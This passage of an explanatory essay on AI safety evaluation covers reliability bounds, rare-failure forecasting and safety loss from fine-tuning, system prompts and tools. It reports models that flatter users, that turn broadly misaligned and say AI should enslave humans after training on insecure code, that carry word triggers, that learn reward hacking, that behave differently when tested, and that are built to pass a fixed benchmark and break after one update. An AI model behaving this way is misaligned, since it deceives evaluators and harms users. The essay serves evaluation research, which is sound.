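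The result also holds only if the conditions of use stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive in operation, and that a product's reliability is always specific to its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

### Conservative Bayesian bounds

Later researchers tried to avoid choosing a complete set of prior beliefs, because few engineers can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic prediction compatible with them.

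Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a single belief, the probability F that the software has no relevant fault at all. If it does have one, it fails with some unknown probability q each time someone uses it. After s clean uses, the chance that the next t will also be clean is

[F + (1 − F)(1 − q)^(s+t)] / [F + (1 − F)(1 − q)^s].

The assessor doesn't know q and so uses whichever value makes this chance lowest. That value is never extreme, because a fault with a very high q would almost certainly have shown up already, and one with a very low q would hardly matter. For software with a 50% prior chance of being fault-free, one clean year gives a chance of more than 80% of a second clean year, even in the worst case. Over longer periods, the guaranteed chance falls back towards the original 50%.

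For the model with an 80% chance of having no fault, the formula puts the chance of a million clean conversations after 3,000 clean tests at about 80.3% at least, so the tests have added 0.3 percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who saw the same tests, gave a clean million only a 0.3% chance. The predictions differ because the observers started with different beliefs, and when the period of use is this much longer than the test, the prediction depends mostly on those beliefs.

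Pessimistic assumptions can also increase the number of clean tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. If the assessor treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 clean tests are needed. If the assessor specifies only how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of three ranges, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

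One response is to approve only limited use at first. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that an aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights, while flight tests before certification might supply only 1,000. Those tests can't establish that the aircraft will be safe over its whole lifetime. But together with confidence in how the software was built, they may be enough to justify flying a small fleet for six months. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for flying a larger fleet for the next six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative bound.

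### What the bound needs

The 3/n bound holds only if the evaluator draws the tests from the real distribution of use. If 3,000 test conversations are all short and in English, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in long conversations or in Welsh. For this reason, some developers now test on samples of real conversations, though the bound would still not hold if the model recognised a test and behaved differently.

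Evidence from one setting can carry over to another to some extent, but this requires a further assumption. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a self-driving vehicle example in which the assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old. With 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the conservative confidence in the vehicle is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 89.9%, where it is levelling off.

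The tests must also be independent, and repeating a prompt often doesn't add an independent test. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always fails or always passes. The 3,000 results then contain only 300 independent pieces of evidence, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three attempts, while a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures, and several failed every time. Repeats are still useful, however. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict from 20 responses for only 92.5% of prompts.

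Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that an accumulation of clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system. This happens when the assessor starts with too little confidence and has some doubt that the tests are independent. Software whose failures come in clusters can run for a long time without failing, so a long clean run may be a sign of clustering rather than a low failure rate.

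Finally, the grader has to catch the failures. If it catches only a proportion g of them, the evaluator sees failures at the rate g × p, and the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(g × n). If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical researchers that when a trial reports no side effects, they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

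As computing gets cheaper, the grader is likely to become a more serious limit than the number of tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers can now simulate very large numbers of tests. Confidence then depends more on whether engineers can trust the testing equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct.

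### Adversarial tests

Evaluators often choose tests because they expect the model to fail them. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and look for inputs that produce harmful behaviour. Ordinary users rarely send such inputs, so red teaming breaks the first condition of the 3/n bound. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the evaluator can't conclude that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary conversations will go wrong. If 30 of them succeed, the evaluator can't conclude that the failure rate in use is 1%.

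Such tests can still reveal far more about rare faults. According to Kaur, the value of a clean result depends on how much the test's results differ between safe and unsafe models. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of models with a dangerous fault and 10% of models without it. One failed attack then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. In the earlier example, it would lower the probability of the fault from 20% to about 2.7%, however rarely the fault appears in ordinary use. By comparison, 3,000 ordinary tests lowered the probability of the one-in-100,000 fault only to 19.5%.

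Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and evaluators seldom know the real ones. A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make an attack a good test. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and also 90% of safe ones, its failure on a particular model gives no evidence about whether that model is safe.

### Forecasting rare failures

A count of failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time an evaluator tries it and still have a one in 1,000 chance of complying.

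Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows fairly regularly as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. These scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, and extending the line forecasts the score of the worst query in a much larger set. For example, a developer can use 1,000 queries to measure how the threshold for the top 1% compares with that for the top 0.1%, then extrapolate to the worst query in 100,000.

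To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then made forecasts from small subsets. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the worst query in 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. Across their tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

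Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for whether the model would give useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, which is still far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and warn that with ten data points, the forecast is sensitive to which queries the evaluation happens to include. A fault with an unusual trigger would be even harder to forecast, because there may be no trend to extrapolate if no test query comes near the trigger.

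Later methods try to estimate small probabilities more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It then samples from that version and corrects for how much less likely each answer is in the original, a technique called importance sampling. This method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. Each estimate applies to only one query, so a developer would still have to know which queries matter.

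Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead, and need only the model's replies. Their method moves towards more extreme behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. If one prompt in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second and one in ten of those reaches the third, the probability of reaching the third stage is one in 1,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for excessively long answers and, in the ten models with public weights, for endless repetition, using as few as 200 evaluations. A mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate how often users will meet these failures.

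### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these methods helps with a property that nobody measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please its users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

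OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing a model update. The automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good". OpenAI also compared the update with the existing version by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

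Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the good results over their impressions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The graders caught almost none of the sycophantic answers, so no number of clean tests could have put a useful limit on how common those answers were. The fault does not seem to have been rare, since OpenAI recognised it within two days of the full release. If it had appeared in, say, one conversation in 20, an evaluator with a reliable test would have had about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 60 conversations.

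The fault may even have improved the model's results in the user trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the fault. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also used such ratings as one measure in its trials with users, so a model could score well because it had learned to please people.

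OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was only testers' judgement and the other results looked good.

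## Further training after the test

The failure bounds from a clean evaluation apply only to the weights that were tested, and further training changes those weights. Developers often retrain their models between releases, and companies that build products on a model may fine-tune it for their own work. The more this training unintentionally changes the model's behaviour, the less useful the earlier result is.

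### Why training for one skill affects others

Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. It then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − α × gradient.

The gradient records how the loss responds to each weight, and α sets the size of the step.

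The loss depends only on the examples in the batch. If these are all school mathematics problems, an adjustment that also makes the model more likely to help with a weapon does not raise the loss, so training does not correct it. Mathematics training can also change refusals because they are not stored in separate weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says there is "no firewall" between the weights behind safety and those behind capability.

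Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, studied how further training affected the weights and safety of Qwen3-8B, an open model. They first trained a copy on harmful answers and recorded the direction in which its weights moved. They then trained the original on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. The original's weights moved steadily in that same direction, and the safety score of its answers fell from about 5 to below 1.

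The model may still recognise a harmful request after such training. In models that take spoken input, developers usually freeze the part that processes sound, so fine-tuning can't alter it. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) found in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* that these models still detected harmful content internally but stopped refusing it. They believe that in text models, fine-tuning damages both abilities.

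### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on two similar datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Both models gave more harmful answers on average than before.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable this effect is. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from either collection, for up to five epochs (passes through the data), and then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case. They also ran each training five times with a different random seed, which changes only the random parts of training. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Two companies using the same model, data and settings could therefore end up with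 products that differ noticeably in safety.

The loss also varies widely between models and kinds of data. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, trained four open models for one epoch on harmless data and measured their average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
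|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on mathematics did little damage to any of the models, while training on Dolly did a lot to all of them. Training on code barely changed the refusal rate of Qwen3 4B but cut that of Llama 3.2 3B from 78.1% to 13.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The refusal rate also depends on the test used. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one set and 22.1% in another.

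Safety sometimes holds or improves after further training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Roh and colleagues saw both outcomes in one model, Kimi-Audio, which originally complied with 4.6% of harmful spoken requests. Training it on a random half of a set of harmless recordings lowered this to 2.9%, while training it on a random three quarters raised it to 32.7%. Training it on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests raised it to 87.1%.

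These differences have at least two likely causes. One is how new the material is to the model. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human answers in their data with the Llama model's own, training did far less harm, and in one case safety improved after the first epoch. The other is the change in behaviour that the examples teach. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that a model can lose its refusals if training repeatedly teaches it to answer where it would have refused, even when every question and answer is harmless. In their experiments, ordinary harmless data taught little of this change and did comparatively modest damage.

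That last result seems to conflict with the large losses in the table, especially as both teams used the same two Llama models. But their data and training settings differed, and these evidently matter a great deal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports another sizeable loss for Llama 3.1 8B, whose refusal rates fell to between 60.5% and 65.5% after standard fine-tuning on OpenOrca, also a general instruction dataset.

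None of this shows in the model's performance on the new task. Seth and colleagues trained a model to assess credit risk on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, however, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell by just two, but biased answers rose from 16 to 23, which is harder to attribute to chance. The original model already did poorly on these prompts, and a general safety pass would not have revealed that either.

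### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow bad habit can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (they expressed harmful aims or attitudes), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

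Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from the code itself.

Repeating a standard refusal test could miss the change completely, because the models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for replies formatted like the training data, and some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in code. The researchers could also produce models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word.

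The 20% figure probably overstates how common such answers would be on other questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team chose those eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts and repeated the insecure-code training on 12 open models, twice each. Only two models became significantly misaligned both times, and three more did so once.

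The two models consistently affected were the largest instruction-trained models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. Experiments on small models may therefore underestimate the risk for the large models that most people use. Across all the models, those that started with better alignment scores tended to lose more. This counts against treating a high score as a sign of durability, although a model with a high score also has more room to drop.

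Other work suggests that the effect is real but unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers evened out superficial features of the training data, further training could push the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. A developer who saw only the first result could easily conclude too much from it.

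Screening the data for harmful content does not remove the risk. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers. They deleted any sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

### When the change appears during training

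In the Qwen3-8B experiment, unwanted changes built up unevenly. The weights moved quickly in the harmful direction at first, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and most of the drop in the score came after that. Reassuring results from early checkpoints would therefore have been a poor guide to the finished model's safety.

There is some disagreement about whether developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten steps as it learned to write either secure or insecure code. The two versions began to differ in alignment after about 40 steps, while their coding skill was still improving. The researchers doubted that early stopping would be a simple remedy.

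Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic. In five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment on their benchmark, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its alignment deteriorated. But "no significant misalignment" means only that 720 answers showed no clear difference from those of a model trained on secure code, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed. Choosing an earlier checkpoint also failed when the training data consisted of reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned so early that no checkpoint combined 90% of the skill with acceptable alignment scores.

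Misalignment can also arise from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. In November 2025, Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. Its scores on several unrelated tests of misalignment rose sharply when it learned to cheat. Later safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this broader misalignment, which fits the earlier finding about insecure code that users had asked for.

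The cause may also lie in an earlier stage of training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found that models learned reward hacking even when only 1% of their fine-tuning data showed it. The behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and became stronger and spread to other kinds of task as a result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a similar spread in two open models trained on specific cheats. After this training, the models' coding style depended more on what they believed the grader would reward, even though the cheats had nothing to do with style.

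Remedies for misalignment can also become less effective with further training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that suppresses emergent misalignment by restricting certain internal features of the model during training. It worked well for one epoch, but the misalignment eventually returned when training continued. A pass after the first epoch would have been accurate at the time, but would soon have stopped reflecting the model's behaviour.

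### The theorem of Bakman and colleagues

All these studies measured what happened to particular models. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers can guarantee its behaviour after an update.

A very small model shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by two weights, which are 1 and 1 in one version and 10 and 0.1 in another. Both versions always return the input unchanged, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Each then gets one training step on the same example, with an input of 1 and a desired answer of 2. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate α is 0.1, the first version's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and its answer rises from 1 to 1.21. The second version's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its answer rises from 1 to about 11. The same training step affects the two versions so differently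 because the gradient depends on the individual weights, not just their product.

A large network's weights can be rearranged in a vast number of ways without changing any of its answers. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, for a given list of forbidden answers and any set of training examples, even harmless ones, a model can avoid every forbidden answer before training and give one after a single training step. Another model that gives exactly the same answers before the step can stay safe after it. Even an evaluator with unlimited questions could not tell the two apart before the step, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of exactly one between them. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers that can appear after the step has no fixed limit and can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

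To check that this is possible in real language models, the team deliberately built a fragile version of Llama 3.2 3B. They gave it and the ordinary version the AdvBench requests and used a classifier to measure the share of safe answers. The fragile model scored 0.954 and the ordinary one 0.975, so both would have looked acceptable. After one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, the fragile model's score fell to 0.085, while the ordinary model scored 0.973.

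Unlike the theorem's models, the two models were not perfectly identical before the update, so a more thorough test might have told them apart. Bakman and colleagues accept this but argue that someone who knew a fixed benchmark in advance could build a fragile model that passed it.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that ordinary models are likely to fail. The researchers leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises unintentionally. The ordinary models they tested mostly kept similar safety scores. The largest fall on AdvBench at the main step size was in Mistral 7B, from 0.852 to 0.786 after a step on mathematics problems. The effect on the fragile Llama model also depended on the kind of data. A step on Dolly lowered its score to 0.223, but a step on mathematics problems left it at 0.923.

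A model that withstands one training step may not withstand a whole training run. The ordinary Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly higher on AdvBench, at 0.987, after a single step on Dolly. In experiments by Seth and colleagues, the same model's average refusal rate fell by 44.2 points after a full epoch on Dolly. The tests were different, but the contrast suggests that the usual danger for ordinary models is that many small steps add up.

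The theorem also covers only tests of the model's answers. An evaluator who can inspect the weights, or update a copy of the model and test it again, has information that the theorem assumes is unavailable.

### Models that learn during use

So far, each update has produced a new checkpoint that someone could test. Most current models work this way, and their weights stay fixed while people use them. A model that remembers a user's name usually looks it up in stored text, and deleting that text removes the memory. Under continual learning, the weights themselves change as people use the model, so there is no finished version to evaluate.

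The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant. CodeBot passes its safety tests and then learns from the suggestions its users accept or reject. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons, such as testing their own company's security. CodeBot gradually learns that it should usually comply when users object. After six months it may refuse far less often, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change its policy. It may also have learned more about exploiting software from conversations with security researchers, so an earlier finding that it lacked a dangerous skill could also be out of date.

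Constant testing would be only a partial solution. If CodeBot also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but the result would apply only to that copy, and the version in use would already have changed.

Another proposal is to limit how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and to require new tests once it reaches the limit. Choosing what to measure is difficult. In Qwen3-8B, a large change in the weights lowered the safety score by one point, and a smaller, later change lowered it by more than three. In the two-weight example, the same training step changed one answer by 0.21 and the other by about 10. A limit on distance would therefore have to be calibrated for each model and combined with tests of behaviour. The Initiative also suggests keeping logs of what a model learns and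 separating the parts that produce safe behaviour from the parts that continue to learn.

Continual learning after the test is mostly a future problem. In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that it had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models, and the author thought it was still fairly distant.

### Testing after trial updates

Some claims can still hold after further training if the amount and kind of training are known. Seth and colleagues found that one epoch of training on mathematics lowered the average refusal rates of four models by between zero and 5.6 percentage points. A developer who plans similar training for a similar model can reasonably expect it to keep most of its refusals, though four single runs are limited evidence. A more precise claim, such as that a model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests, would no longer hold, because even a drop of 2.8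 percentage points would add about 28 failures per 1,000.

The original pass also still applies to the original weights, so a developer that has kept them can return to a version with known results, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

An evaluator can better predict a model's later behaviour by training a copy of it in the way customers are likely to, then repeating the safety tests on that copy. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) builds this step into a benchmark for models that generate images. The benchmark scores a model's safety, fine-tunes the model on harmless pictures, and measures how much more harmful its output becomes. Many safety methods that looked strong before the fine-tuning failed afterwards.

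If the developer then releases the updated copy, the second test is a new evaluation of the weights being released. If customers will make their own updates, each trial is one sample of the updates they might make. Suppose an evaluator picks 30 updates at random from those that customers really make, and all 30 leave the model within an agreed limit. By the rule of three, the evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 10% of such updates would break the limit. This applies only if the 30 are independent, so 30 runs on one dataset with different seeds would not be enough. Varying the seed is still worthwhile, because changing it alone moved one of Fraser and colleagues' results by nine points.

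The tests after the update need to cover the new use as well as the old one. In the credit-risk case, tests with general harmful requests found a four-point loss, and only prompts about lending revealed the rise in biased answers. Tests that measure only refusals would also miss much emergent misalignment.

If a trial reveals damage, developers can often repair it. Seth and colleagues raised the refusal rate of their worst case, the Llama model trained on code, from 13.6% to 99.1%. But the repaired model needs its own evaluation, because the repair was further training and a model can reach 99.1% partly by refusing harmless requests too.

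Trial updates can give an informative likelihood ratio when tests of the original model do not, because they can separate two models whose answers were identical beforehand, but only if the trial resembles the real update. An evaluator who trained the fragile Llama model on mathematics problems as a trial would have seen it score 0.923 and probably approved it. A customer who then trained it on Alpaca would have ended up with a model that scored 0.085.

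## The same weights in new settings

A model's behaviour can change even when nobody touches its weights. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C).

A model's behaviour can depend on its weights, on what developers build around them (including the system prompt, memory and tools), and on the context of use, such as who the users are and what they want done. A test of the weights alone can determine behaviour only if the other two stay fixed or make no difference.

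One example is a pair of medical advice systems with identical weights. The first returns the model's initial answer to any question, such as one about a drug interaction. The second requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both systems.

A model receives most information about its setting as text. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by descriptions of any tools, stored notes, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word from this whole sequence, so a change anywhere in it can change the answer.

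### The system prompt

Adding one instruction can make a model fail a safety test it previously passed. *History Anchors* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between four actions after a history of three harmful steps. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. When the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent with earlier behaviour, these four models chose unsafe actions in 91–98% of scenarios. By the rule of three, zero failures in 100 scenarios support an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, so the new rates were at least 30 times that bound. But Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose by only 14 percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already chose unsafe actions in 76% of scenarios under the neutral prompt.

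In July 2025, Grok, an xAI chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software that feeds Grok its input mistakenly added old instructions. xAI's staff noticed bad replies the next morning and experimented with the instructions to find the cause. They blamed three lines, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should match the tone of the post, and that it should reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. The company switched off Grok's replies on X about 16 hours after the update.

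In the full statement, which the web page *groks instructies* reproduces, xAI says it first evaluates a new model alone, then connects it to Grok and tests the combination, including the system prompt and tools. By this account, xAI tested the complete system but then changed it. It described the cause as independent of the underlying language model and reported no effect on its other services. This is the company's own diagnosis, though it fits the experiment with the four models. In both cases, the model had an instruction to match earlier content that was harmful. The harmful history alone had no effect on the four models, so a test that varied only the history would have missed the problem.

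System prompts can make a model look better at recognising unsafe requests than it is. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) compared eight types of prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The prompts mainly changed how willing a model was to refuse, and had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well it could tell unsafe requests from safe ones. A pass under a strict prompt may therefore depend partly on a general reluctance to answer, which an operator could remove with a more permissive prompt.

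### Tools and agent software

When a developer gives a model tools, the model's input also includes descriptions of those tools and the results of each use. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of this change separately by giving eight open models the same harmful requests in four settings: an ordinary conversation, one with a system prompt written for an agent, one with relevant tools visible, and one with an instruction to use a tool. The table shows the refusal rates for five of the models.

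| Model | Conversation | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in words | Instruction to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent-style prompt made little consistent difference. Refusals fell in every model once the tools were visible, and fell further when the researchers told the model to use one. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across the eight models. Results in conversation predicted the size of the drop poorly. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B, for example, began within a point of each other but ended 68 points apart.

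The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, but the level of apparent harm needed to produce a refusal was much higher. Some of the gap may come from differences in scoring, because a judge model scored the conversations while a program looked for harmful tool calls in the other conditions.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The tools could zoom in on an image, label its contents, read text or run code. With these tools available, the average rate at which models failed to refuse harmful requests rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. Every model did worse, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

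The researchers propose two explanations. Tool results may bury the original request under other text, or they may lead the model to describe what it has found instead of considering whether to help. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this alone proves little, since a model that is going to comply will also tend to use more tools. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced failures in every model, which is better evidence for the first explanation. The content of the results seems to matter less, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as the real one (34.2% and 34.0%).

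Agent software also controls how a task reaches the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, directly and through three kinds of agent software. Two kinds changed the average safety score by less than two points. One of these was ReAct, a loop of reasoning and tool calls that Takehi and colleagues also used. Their results probably differ because Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals, whereas Takehi and colleagues tested refusals of harmful requests.

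The third kind of software, called map-reduce, lowered the average score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies treated them as open questions. Effects also varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't apply a single correction for agent software to every model's test results.

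### Language

A translated request may mean the same thing to a person, but the model receives a different sequence of symbols. If most of the refusals in its training were in English, it may refuse less reliably in Yoruba.

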